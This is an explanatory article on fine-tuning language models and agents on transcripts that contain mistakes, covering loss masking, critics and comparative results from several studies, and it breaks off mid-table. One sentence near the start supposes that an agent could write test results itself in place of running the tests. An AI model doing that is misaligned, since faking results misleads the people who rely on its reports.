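# Training language models on transcripts that contain errors they should not imitate

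## What does a model learn from a transcript that contains a mistake?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a very large collection of documents, then often on examples of the work they want from it, such as solved mathematics problems, conversations, or records of a software agent fixing a bug. An agent is a language model that works through a task by issuing commands, reading the results, and issuing more. A transcript is the full record of such work, including the model's steps and whatever the environment returned. Many papers call this a "trajectory".

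Transcripts of real work contain mistakes. An agent opens the wrong file, misreads an error message, or gets a sum wrong and then redoes it correctly. Training on a transcript makes the model more likely to produce similar text, so the developer has to decide what to do about error steps, the steps that the trained model should not reproduce. Deleting every transcript that contains an error step would also remove those in which an agent notices and repairs a mistake, which are among the few places where a model could learn to do that.

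### The loss, and what agent training leaves out of it

A model reads and writes text as tokens: short words, pieces of longer words, digits, punctuation marks. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model so that the tokens of chosen example transcripts become more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the loss, which is minus the log probability of each token given everything before it, added up over the transcript:

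L = − Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise. During training, the context is always the transcript's own earlier tokens, even where the model would have written something different.

Agent developers normally set the switch to 0 for text that the model did not write. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) uses this form of the loss and excludes users' messages and tool outputs. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) also excludes tool outputs, across 30,395 transcripts, and the technical report *Motif 3* (2026) counts a prediction only when its target token belongs to the assistant's response. *FaithEyes* (2026) explains that the model should learn to produce code and answers, not to predict the environment's feedback. An agent trained too much on predicting test results might write the results itself instead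 of running the tests.

Text excluded from the loss still affects training, because it stays in the context of the tokens that are included. *ACC* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) traces this indirect influence and finds that a tool output affects training mainly through the next action, and only weakly through the final answer many steps later.

None of these exclusions touches the model's own mistakes. Under the usual settings, *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out, every response that stays in the data is a target for imitation, flaws included. Take a very short transcript:

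*17 × 6 = 112. That is wrong. 17 × 6 = 102.*

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that each number and the remark in the middle are single tokens, and that the model already multiplies well. The probabilities below are invented, but a competent model might start with similar ones.

| Part of the transcript | Probability before training | Loss | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
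| That is wrong. | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 |
| 102, at the second attempt | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from differentiating the loss. A model gives each candidate token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. A training step raises the target token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability, so every part of the transcript becomes more likely. The wrong answer's score rises most because it had the lowest probability, while the right answer's score barely rises. The same step also lowers the score of every competing token in proportion to that token's probability. If 102 had a probability of 0.97 at the first attempt, it takes nearly all of that reduction.

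What the model learns depends on how common the mistake is, since other transcripts in the data will show 17 × 6 = 102 at the first attempt. If a share f of the transcripts contain 112 there and the rest contain 102, the average loss at that position is lowest when the model gives 112 a probability of f. A model that made errors 1% of the time will drift towards 5% if it trains on data with a 5% error rate, while one that made them 20% of the time would improve on the same data. The direction of this pressure is clear enough, but real networks do not match frequencies problem by problem, because what they learn in one context carries over to others, including from the first attempt at a calculation to the second.

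### First errors, recognition and repair

The log of a product is a sum of logs, so the loss on the multiplication transcript splits into a term for writing 112, a term for objecting to it, and a term for then writing 102. These terms correspond to three rates that training can change separately. The first-error rate, e, is how often the model makes an error when there have been none so far. It covers all such errors, while the first loss term covers only writing 112. The recognition rate, r, is how often the model notices an error it has made. The repair rate, c, is how often it produces the right step after noticing. Ordinary training on the transcript pushes all three rates up, but a developer wants to raise only r and c.

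On a single-step task, the model's final answer is wrong in a fraction e(1 − rc) of cases. Final accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a model has learned from corrections. A model with e = 0.01 that never notices its errors gives a wrong final answer 1% of the time. If training raises e to 0.05 and both r and c to 0.9, the final error rate is 0.95%, almost unchanged, even though the model now makes errors five times as often.

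Measuring recognition and repair requires starting from an error. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) cut a worked solution off immediately after its first wrong step and let the model continue. They then checked whether the model flagged the error in the next step and got the step after that right. Their correction rate is a share of all errors, so it equals the recognition rate r times c, the share of recognized errors that are corrected. For example, a model that flags 80 errors in 100 and corrects 40 of them has r = 0.8 and c = 0.5. They did not count false alarms, where a model "corrects" a step that was already right. A high recognition rate means little without a false-alarm count, because a model that flagged every step as wrong would score 100%.

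In practice, how often a model notices its errors can differ widely from how often it fixes them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 school mathematics problems, then tested them on the ones they got wrong. GPT-3.5 judged 82% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, but fixed only 27% when told to check and correct its work. Claude 3 Haiku judged just 10% of its wrong solutions to be wrong, yet fixed 29%, presumably because it solved many problems afresh and reached the right answer without identifying an error. The study is small, and since Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, GPT-3.5's 82% could partly reflect a tendency to call any solution incorrect. Even so, the results show that measuring one rate is not a substitute for measuring the other.

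All three rates also depend on how the developer turns probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The program divides every score by the temperature before converting scores into probabilities, so values below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens. Suppose that after training, the model gives 102 a probability of 0.94 at the first attempt and 112 a probability of 0.05. It then writes 112 in 5% of attempts at temperature 1, in about 1.5% at 0.7, and never under greedy decoding. An experiment that uses only greedy decoding can therefore miss a real rise in the first-error rate if the wrong token remains less likely than the correct one. Wu and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results, but repeated them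 at temperatures 0.7 and 1.0 and found no significant difference.

### What deletion costs

Developers usually try to exclude bad examples through rejection fine-tuning. For each problem, they sample several transcripts from a model, often a stronger "teacher", and train only on those whose final result passes a check. The check compares the final answer with a known one in mathematics, and runs the project's tests in software engineering.

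Filtering out failed transcripts does help. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 successful agent transcripts, and separately on the same 5,000 plus 5,000 failed ones. The model trained only on successes resolved 30.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, while the model trained on both resolved 28.5%.

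Discarding failed runs is also wasteful. About 61% of the runs in the collection that Slinko and colleagues drew on had failed, and its original makers had thrown them all away. The loss is greatest on hard problems. *From Patches to Trajectories* reports that, with two different teacher models, 70.2% and 64.7% of the tasks in a software training set contributed nothing because the teacher never produced a passing fix. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts at a set of mathematics problems and found that the model nearly always failed on about 18% of them. Among problems with mixed results, those with higher error rates tended to produce a wider variety of wrong answers (a correlation of 0.55). So a filter on final answers removes most of the evidence about how models fail on the problems where they fail most often.

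The filter also does not remove mistakes from the transcripts it keeps, because it checks only the final result. When Slinko and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade every step, it marked 4.1% of steps in successful transcripts as harmful, surprisingly close to the 7.1% in failed ones. In 7.6% and 9.3% of the retained transcripts, the teachers in *From Patches to Trajectories* passed the tests but used all 100 allowed steps without declaring the job finished. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which concerns agents that operate graphical interfaces, also says that successful transcripts can include wrong actions and that failed ones can include correct steps and useful reflections.

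### Covariate shift

A model trained only on error-free transcripts would still make occasional mistakes in use, and the chance of making at least one grows with the length of the task. If each step is right with probability 0.99, the chance of finishing 50 steps without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with step accuracy p can complete tasks of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. At 99% accuracy, it completes 69 steps half the time, and at 99.9%, nearly 700. The paper states that this assumes accuracy stays constant and the model never corrects its errors.

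If a model recognizes 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those it recognizes, and a repaired step counts as a success, its chance of getting through the 50 steps rises from 61% to 91%. If the training that taught it to repair errors also raised its first-error rate from 1% to 5%, the chance would fall to 62%, about what it was without repair.

A model cannot learn those repairs from clean transcripts, because they contain no mistakes. It learns only what to write after correct steps. In use, the model's own output becomes its context, so after one mistake it is continuing a kind of text that its fine-tuning examples never contained. This mismatch between the situations in training and those a model's own behaviour creates in use is called covariate shift, a term that also applies to robots and self-driving cars. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes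 how small errors then accumulate, each taking the learner further from anything its teacher demonstrated.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic analysis. If a learner errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps on its own. The bound grows with the square of T because one mistake can lead to others. For example, a model that errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake, and on every step after that, makes an average of 10.9 mistakes over 50 steps and 37 over 100. If its mistakes had no after-effects, it would average 0.5 over 50 steps. The paper's remedy is to let the learner act and have the teacher label the situations that result, which amounts to training on the learner's own errors.

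That quadratic growth is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that when a student is trained with the log loss, as language models are, its shortfall grows only in proportion to the task's length under three conditions. The teacher must always do the same thing in the same situation, the student must be able to represent the teacher exactly, and one set of parameters must serve every step. Language models meet the last condition, but the first two are doubtful because a teacher model usually samples its output at random and the student is often much smaller. For teachers that act at random, the paper proves that quadratic growth is unavoidable in general.

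Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student model on a larger teacher model's transcripts, had the student attempt 100 software tasks at temperature 0.7, and measured how far the two models' token probabilities diverged in the contexts the student reached. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose gradually to 0.126 as training on the teacher's transcripts continued. It stayed near 0.10 when the student took some of the steps during data collection and the teacher labelled what followed. Covariate shift would produce the later rise, though ordinary overfitting could also contribute.

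Past errors can put a model in an unfamiliar situation, but they can also become a pattern that the model continues. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns, and made a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even for very large models that were almost perfect when the history had no errors. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, or because the earlier reasoning is no longer in the context.

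Ordinary training data seldom show a correction. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "Wait" and "However" as signs of correction in popular fine-tuning collections. The median example had none in five ordinary collections, compared with 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Tsui then planted identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own half-finished answer. On average, fourteen models without reasoning training reached the right answer 64.5% less often when the error was in their own answer than when it was in the user's message. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of corrections closed 76% of that gap, and appending "Wait" closed 89% without any training.

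So the models could catch most planted errors but did not do so habitually, and that habit is easy to teach. However, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, even when those errors were shown in a user's message.

### Corrected errors and unnoticed ones

The multiplication transcript is the easy case because it includes an explicit statement of where the mistake is. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents for data analysis, defines a wider class, recoverable errors, as local mistakes that do not spoil the final answer and that later steps either correct or safely bypass. An agent that gets a "file not found" message and tries another path has bypassed its error without commenting on it, though the message still marks the failed step.

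Other transcripts give no sign that an error occurred. In "17 × 6 = 112. Six boxes cost 112 dollars.", the second sentence reuses the wrong product. Training on this raises the probability of 112, as before. It also trains the model to continue from a wrong product as though it were right, which lowers the recognition rate. Excluding only the first 112 from the loss would leave the second effect in place.

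A developer with flawed transcripts has five broad options, which can be combined:

- Discard the transcript, and lose its good steps along with the bad.
- Mask the error, so that 112 stays visible as context but drops out of the loss.
- Push the error down, with an extra loss term that makes 112 less probable.
- Label the flawed text as flawed, so that the model learns to produce it only when the label is present.
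- Supply corrections, by writing or collecting the step that notices the error and the step that repairs it.

All of these except discarding whole transcripts require someone to know where the error is, which is the hard part when the error went unnoticed. Slinko and colleagues compared their automatic grader with human labels on 444 steps. The grader caught 28% of the harmful steps, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. If it were equally accurate on the full data, the true share of harmful steps would be about twice the share it flagged, or roughly 9% in the successful transcripts and 15% in the failed ones.

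## How can a mistake stay in the transcript without being trained on?

The switch that keeps tool outputs out of the loss can do the same for the model's own mistakes. Loss masking sets it to 0 for the tokens of an error step, while those tokens stay in the context of everything that follows:

L = − (1/N) Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here mₜ is 0 for text from the environment and for error steps, and 1 for the rest of the model's text. N is a token count that turns the sum into an average. In the multiplication transcript, the mask removes the largest of the three terms:

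| Part of the transcript | m | Loss without the mask | Loss with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 0 | 4.61 | 0 |
| That is wrong. | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 102, at the second attempt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The total before dividing by N falls from 7.62 to 3.01. The model still learns to object to 112, because 112 is in the context when it predicts "That is wrong.", and to write 102 afterwards. So training still raises the recognition and repair rates, but it no longer directly raises the first-error rate.

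*Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses almost this pattern. Its transcripts contain an answer, a critique and, if the critique finds an error, a revision. The loss excludes a wrong first answer but includes the critique and the revision. If the first answer is right, an end-of-text token follows the critique, so the model also learns to stop when there is nothing to correct.

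Masking also changes what the model learns to write as its first attempt. Without a mask, training pulls the probability of 112 there towards f, the share of transcripts in which 112 is the first attempt. If the mask covers every 112, only the transcripts with 102 contribute to the loss at that point, and the loss is lowest when the probability of 112 is zero.

The choice of N, the token count by which the loss is divided, matters when a mask covers most of a transcript. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on the open agent model ROME, counts only the tokens that remain in the loss. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also counts the masked tokens, so the remaining tokens keep their original weight. If a mask covered 90% of a transcript's tokens, ROME's formula would give each remaining token ten times as much weight as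 the other formula would.

### How much to mask

A mask can cover a few tokens, a sentence, or a whole turn, which is everything the model writes between two responses from the environment. In agent papers, a "step" is usually one turn and contains both reasoning and a command. In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) masked whole turns when training small models to analyse satellite data. They masked 2,887 of 17,816 turns, which held about 17% of the tokens they would otherwise have trained on.

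Masking a whole turn is easy, but the turn can contain both good and bad text. In Ouyang and colleagues' format, each turn after the first starts with a short diagnosis of the previous result, followed by code. If an agent fails twice in a row, masking the second failed turn also excludes its diagnosis of the first failure from training. That diagnosis may have been wrong, since the next attempt failed too, but it may have been a good example of recognizing an error.

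In one case described by Slinko and colleagues, an agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug, and one line of the script was faulty. They did not label the step as a mistake, because the rest of the script was correct. A mask based on their labels would therefore leave the faulty line in the training loss, whereas a token-level mask could exclude only that line.

Liu and colleagues mask single sentences to fix a different flaw. They generate transcripts with a written guide in the agent's context, then remove the guide and train on the transcripts. Models trained this way sometimes cite a guide that they cannot see. To prevent this, the researchers mask only the sentences that mention the guide and keep the rest of each turn in the loss. On an online shopping task, this cut the share of test transcripts that cited a guide from 46.0% to 3.4%. Reducing the weight of those sentences instead of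 masking them was less effective.

A developer can also mask turns based on which model wrote them, without judging any steps. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a student model starts a task, an expert model takes over partway through, and the loss covers only the expert's turns. This excludes the student's good steps from the loss along with its errors, and the developer has to discard any transcript in which the student finishes before the handover.

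### Finding errors from messages and logs

The easiest way to find error steps is to look for error messages. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searches the terminal's output for text patterns that indicate an error, and masks the response that caused it. One of its examples of an avoidable error is a request to view lines 345 to 381 of a 380-line file.

The mask does not cover errors that arise from reproducing a bug or running tests. A software agent often starts by writing a script that triggers the reported bug, and a crash then means that the script works. Masking these errors would remove good debugging practice from the training signal.

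ROME's developers instead identify failed turns from execution logs, which record failed tool calls and programs, including type mismatches, syntax errors and timeouts. One switch is set to 0 for these turns, and a second is set to 0 for turns that are irrelevant to the current subtask. A turn counts toward the loss only if both switches are 1.

The environment that Ouyang and colleagues use also logs broken rules and repeated actions. Before running any code, it checks whether the agent has skipped a required stage or resubmitted exactly the same code. While the code runs, it records exceptions and tool calls repeated with the same arguments. A search for crashes alone would miss repeated calls that don't crash.

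Logs are easy to use at scale, but they record what happened without showing whether the choice was sensible. A mask based on failures can therefore treat reasonable actions as mistakes, such as a call that timed out because the server was slow, or an attempt to open a file as a quick way to find out whether it exists.

### Errors that raise no message

Some mistakes produce no error message, such as writing "17 × 6 = 112" or editing the wrong function in a way that still runs. Tao and colleagues tracked how their agents failed over four passes through the training data. At first, the agents often failed to reproduce the bug, and then they tended to run out of turns. Later, the main problems were looking or editing in the wrong place and writing fixes that did not work. A filter for error messages would miss many mistakes like these in the training data. However, the easier problems may have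 disappeared first, so the results do not show that the filter caused this pattern.

Another model, a critic, can look for silent errors by reading the transcript. In Slinko and colleagues' experiment, the critic first works out a short ideal solution, then compares every step with it. In their paper, the critic labels each step good, unnecessary or harmful. Their blog post calls harmful steps "mistakes" and adds a fourth label, "recover", for steps that repair an earlier error. The mask covers only the harmful steps. Labelling 5,000 transcripts cost $660, or about 13 cents each.

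Critics can find mistakes that would not appear in any log. In a worked example from the blog post, one step counts as a mistake because the agent began editing code before reproducing the bug, contrary to its instructions.

The critic was too lenient, so it left harmful steps in the loss. Slinko and colleagues read 20 failed transcripts themselves and estimated that up to 24% of the steps were mistakes, more than three times the share that the critic flagged. The critic's accuracy on hand-labelled steps suggests a lower share of 15%, but even then about 12% of the steps left in the loss would be harmful. The mask would also remove some steps that were good or merely unnecessary, about 3% of the total.

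The labels overlap, which is part of the difficulty. The critic's instructions define a harmful step as one that departs from the shortest correct path, and list opening irrelevant files as an example, but in the blog post's worked example, opening an unrelated file is only "unnecessary". The critic also judges with hindsight. An agent looking for a bug has to open some files that turn out not to matter, and a stricter critic would mask more of this exploration. Slinko and colleagues suggest asking the critic for a confidence score and tuning the threshold for each dataset.

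Comparing a transcript with a known solution can help locate the error. In *Mechanistic Attention Guidance for Agent Memory Refinement* (2026), a model compares the agent's transcript with an optimal one step by step and reports the first point where the agent departs from it. The paper uses this result to improve an agent's memory, but a developer could also use it to decide where to apply a mask. The procedure finds only one error per transcript, and it could flag a valid alternative route as an error.

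*Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) has the agent write down its current hypothesis about the cause of a bug. A reviewer who can see the real fix rejects wrong hypotheses without revealing the answer. The written hypotheses mark where work on a rejected hypothesis ends and work on its replacement begins. A developer could mask all the work on a rejected hypothesis, even if every command ran normally, though this would also mask any useful reading of the code along the way.

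### Errors inserted on purpose

Developers can easily find errors they inserted themselves. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to find moments in long videos by zooming into smaller and smaller segments. The training transcripts include deliberate moves into the wrong segment. These moves are masked from the loss, but the moves back out or across to the right segment are included.

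*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) used inserted errors to fix a fault in a customer-support agent. In about 5% to 7% of cases, the student model kept repeating a tool call that had returned nothing, even after an automated message that the call had already been made.

To teach the model to escape a loop of repeated calls, the researchers took transcripts in which the first call returned nothing and inserted two identical calls after it. They also added the exact message with which the deployed agent's guard program rejects a third identical call. They masked both inserted calls from the loss. One version of the data then trained the model to end the interaction, and the other trained it to continue with the teacher's original next step. The comparison of the two versions covers unsupported answers and how conversations ended, but not how often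 the loops recurred, so it does not show how well the masked examples fixed the original fault.

### What masking does not stop

Later text may repeat a masked error. If the correction reads "It is not 112 but 102," masking the original 112 still leaves the one in the correction in the loss. The model therefore still learns to write 112, though only after that number has already appeared. Agents also quote failed commands when they explain what went wrong, and mention earlier edits in their final summaries. Masking all of these mentions would remove from training much of the explanation that makes a correction useful.

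Later text may also build on an error that nobody noticed, as with the boxes that cost 112 dollars. This is a particular problem in transcripts of failed runs. A critic may flag the edit that introduced a bug but approve the competent steps that follow, which test or document the faulty code. The model is then still trained on those steps.

The masked error still affects training. For every token, a model computes an internal representation, a list of numbers that it can use at later positions. The prediction of "That is wrong." depends on the representation of 112, so the gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters, passes back through that representation. Because the model uses the same parameters at every position, training on the correction can change the probability of 112 at the first attempt, even though that token has no loss term of its own.

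The direction of this indirect effect is hard to predict. Learning to write 102 at the second attempt may make the model more likely to write it at the first, since the two contexts are similar. Some of the effect is useful. Su and colleagues found that masked tool outputs influence training mainly through the next action. If the same is true of masked errors, they mainly affect how the model represents an error just before responding to it, which is what a developer wants to improve.

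The last gap is that masking an error doesn't train the model on what it should have written instead. Other transcripts fill this gap if they show the right step in the same situation. But if every transcript of a hard problem contains the same mistake, masking it in all of them leaves the model with no direct training on how to get that step right the first time. A model that made the mistake 20% of the time may keep making it about as often, while getting better at repairing it.

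### Adding a clean copy

A second version of the transcript, with the error replaced by "17 × 6 = 102," can supply the missing target. The original, with its error masked, trains the model to notice and fix the mistake, and the copy trains it to answer correctly the first time. The copy has little effect if the model already gives 102 a probability of 0.97. At 0.70, the gradient on 102's logit is ten times larger.

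Replacing a step in an agent's transcript can make the rest inconsistent. If the agent opened the wrong file and the developer corrects the command, the next message from the environment still shows the wrong file's contents. The developer can end the corrected transcript at that step or rerun the task from there. Slinko and colleagues chose masking partly to avoid training on situations that never happened.

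*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to repair failed transcripts from agents that operate mobile phones. If the right action can be worked out without rerunning the task, the developers correct the wrong steps and add the repaired transcript to the fine-tuning data. If the opening steps were right but the request was too ambitious, they change the request to match what those steps achieved.

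Liu and colleagues also tested rewriting as an alternative to masking. A model rewrote each flagged passage so that it made sense without the missing guide, and the new wording counted toward the loss. Processing 2,281 transcripts of visual puzzles cost about $165 when their small detector chose the passages, compared with $1,378 when a large model also did the checking. They also tried to prevent the flaw by telling the teacher not to mention the guide, but the share of affected transcripts in a household task rose from 38.9% to 51.9%, partly because some transcripts now mentioned that instruction.

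### Hiding the error from later text

Loss masking leaves the error in the context for later tokens. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) instead gives the model a backspace action that deletes the previous token. If the model writes 112 after "17 × 6 =" and then a backspace, its context is "17 × 6 =" again.

Training produces the same effect by changing the model's attention, the mechanism by which it reads earlier tokens. After the backspace, the model cannot read the deleted token, so it cannot copy it, and gradients from those later positions do not pass through it. Only the decision to delete still depends on the error. When the model is in use, the program discards the deleted token's stored representation.

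To teach the backspace, Cundy and Ermon insert random tokens into correct text and follow each one with a backspace. At the point where a random token appears, the training target is still the correct token, as if the model had chosen correctly and its finger had slipped on the keyboard. The three approaches therefore train different things at the same points:

| Position | Loss masking | Clean copy | Backspace |
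|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | no target | 102 | 102 |
| Just after 112 | That is wrong. | does not occur | backspace |
| Second attempt | 102, with 112 visible | does not occur | 102, with 112 hidden |

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases, and their method gave higher accuracy than ordinary training. When they inserted wrong digits into four partial answers, the model deleted the digits all four times and then got three of the answers right.

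Besides the backspace, the method uses a different loss, which takes account of text the model generates and penalizes it for differing from the training data. In a separate test on ordinary prose, adding only the backspace to standard training did not help. The score for resemblance to human text was 0.84 with the backspace and 0.85 without it, compared with 0.91 for the full method.

Hiding an error also removes information that could help the model avoid repeating it. After the backspace, the context is the same as before the error, so the model's probabilities are too. Sampling may produce a different answer the second time, but under greedy decoding, a model whose most likely token is 112 would write it, delete it and write it again. If 112 stays visible, the model can learn to try something else.

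Deleting text from an agent's transcript does not undo what its commands have done. An agent that has deleted the wrong file needs a record of the deletion to restore the file.

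## Do agents trained with their mistakes masked perform better?

The simplest test is to train the same model twice on the same transcripts and change only whether the error steps count toward the loss. Several research groups have done this with agents. Masking usually helped, typically by a few percentage points or less. In one experiment it raised the success rate from 30% to 49%, and on one test set it lowered the score by 10 points.

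### Staged mistakes in text games

The largest effect comes from invented text games. *AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o write small worlds with places, objects and a goal, then play both the game master and the player. The worlds contained decoy places and objects so that the player would sometimes go wrong. The game master flagged bad moves, and each transcript had to include at least two errors that the player then corrected.

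They trained LLaMA-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 transcripts. They tested it in five other text environments: household chores (Alfworld), finding objects in a grid of rooms (BabyAI), science experiments (SciWorld), planning puzzles (PDDL) and text adventures (Jericho). The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version completed.

| Training | Alfworld | BabyAI | SciWorld | PDDL | Jericho |
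|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors masked | 48.5 | 37.1 | 7.7 | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| Errors and repairs masked | 40.3 | 34.8 | 4.4 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| New transcripts without errors | 49.3 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Nothing masked | 29.9 | 23.2 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| *Number of test tasks* | *134* | *112* | *90* | *60* | *20* |

Of the 416 tasks, the model trained with errors masked completed about 128, and the model trained on everything completed about 75. Both models saw the same text, so the difference isolates the effect of imitating the error steps. Fu and colleagues report a drop of nearly 75% on SciWorld, but in their table the drop is 57%, from seven tasks to three.

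The model trained on everything also completed fewer tasks than the model whose data had no errors, which completed about 112. It did better only on Jericho, by one task in 20. In this experiment, the harm from imitating errors outweighed the benefit of imitating repairs. Fu and colleagues point out that this contradicts a pretraining experiment by Ye and colleagues, who found little need to mask errors.

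The second row of the table helps explain why training with masked errors beat training on clean data. That model had the errors and repairs in its context but was not trained to imitate either, and it completed about 109 tasks, roughly as many as the model trained on clean data. Training on the repairs added about 19 more. On Alfworld, however, clean data and masked errors worked equally well, even when Fu and colleagues reworded the environment's commands.

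Errors that nobody flagged seem to have been at least as harmful. Fu and colleagues also trained a model on transcripts that had skipped their automatic checks, so some contained invalid actions that the game master had accepted. Averaged over Alfworld and four reworded versions of it, this model completed 25.7% of tasks, compared with 48.5% for the model trained on checked transcripts. Some of the unchecked transcripts also lacked repairs, but that is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model trained on clean transcripts, which had no repairs either, completed 48.8%.

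Heavy training may be one reason the errors did so much damage. Fu and colleagues went through the data ten times and reported the checkpoint with the best average score. They found that performance could keep falling as a model trained longer on unmasked errors. Their main results use greedy decoding, and the masking comparison probably does too. A model that had only learned to make an error 16% of the time, roughly the share of error turns in these transcripts, would seldom make one under greedy decoding. The large drop suggests that in many situations the wrong step had become the most likely one.

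### Software agents

The gains are smaller on real software bugs. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters on about 18,000 transcripts from a much larger teacher model, then tested them on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Removing the mask lowered the smaller model's score from 42.2% to 40.2% and the larger one's from 52.6% to 50.4%. These models had trained on short transcripts before longer ones. Without that ordering, masking raised scores slightly more, by 2.4 points for the smaller model and 3.0 for the larger one. These differences amount to 10 to 15 problems.

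Slinko and colleagues tested more combinations of data, using a critic to decide which steps to mask. Most scores are averages of seven attempts at the whole benchmark. The two scores for training on failed runs alone are averages of 21 and 14 attempts, because they combine results from several trained models. The score before training comes from another group's paper.

| Training data for the 32-billion-parameter model | Problems solved |
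|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed runs, masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful runs | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs | 28.5% |
| The same 10,000 runs, with the failed ones masked | 32.2% |
| The same 10,000 runs, all masked | 29.4% |

Masking mistakes added 1.2 points when the model trained only on failed runs and 3.7 points when it also trained on successful ones. Each comparison used the same transcripts with and without masking.

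Slinko and colleagues emphasize a different comparison. Adding masked failed runs to the successful runs raised the score from 30.9% to 32.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points for the gain. This shows that developers can get some use out of runs they would otherwise discard. But adding the failed runs also doubles the number of transcripts, so the gain could come from having more data. A fairer comparison would be with training on 10,000 successful runs. The collection of about 25,000 runs contained nearly that many successful ones, but Slinko and colleagues did not test this.

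Adding the masked failed runs made the model more consistent but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. It solved 45.8% of the problems at least once in seven attempts, with or without them.

In the last row of the table, also masking the steps the critic flagged as harmful in successful runs lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4%, even though the critic had flagged only 4.1% of the steps in those runs. Many of the flagged steps may have been useful, since only 60% of the critic's flags agreed with human labels. The critic also didn't know whether a run had passed, and a pass is some evidence that the steps were reasonable. The drop could also be partly due to chance differences between training runs.

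### A small average gain and one reversal

In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) used errors that a model had made while attempting tasks. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on half of a set of successful transcripts. As this model attempted the remaining tasks, a larger model wrote an explanation and a corrected action for each step it judged to be wrong. Chen and colleagues kept 708 successful transcripts with such corrections, added them to the first half of the data, and fine-tuned the original Llama-2-7B on the combined set.

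The scores below are average rewards, where 1 means complete success. "New" tasks differ in kind from those in the training data.

| Training | Shopping | Household, familiar | Household, new | Science, familiar | Science, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors masked | 0.618 | 0.716 | 0.719 | 0.664 | 0.660 |
| Nothing masked | 0.595 | 0.816 | 0.719 | 0.620 | 0.576 |
| No correction transcripts | 0.555 | 0.702 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.541 |

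Chen and colleagues report an overall average of 0.672 with masking and 0.665 without it. Masking helped most on new science tasks and made no difference on new household tasks. It hurt performance on familiar household tasks, where the model trained with masking solved about 100 of 140 and the one trained without it solved about 114. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong moves do little damage in the household environment, so a model that had learned to make them could explore more.

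The mask covered little of the training data because only about a fifth of the transcripts contained corrections, and Chen and colleagues had dropped transcripts with many errors. Most of the benefit came from adding the correction transcripts, which raised the average from 0.624 to 0.665 without masking.

### An experiment that counted errors

Of these studies, only Ouyang et al. also measured how often the trained agents made errors. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on 1,200 transcripts in three ways: on error-free transcripts that people had checked, on successful transcripts that contained errors, and on those same transcripts with the error turns masked. They tested the agents on 176 new tasks in satellite data analysis.

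| Model and training | Correct answers | Turns with an error | Right tools, in order | Right tools, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 31.8% | 45.8% | 40.1% | 47.6% |
| 4B, error-free | 33.5% | 57.4% | 44.8% | 54.2% |
| 4B, unmasked | 37.5% | 36.9% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| 4B, masked | 41.5% | 31.6% | 49.4% | 58.6% |
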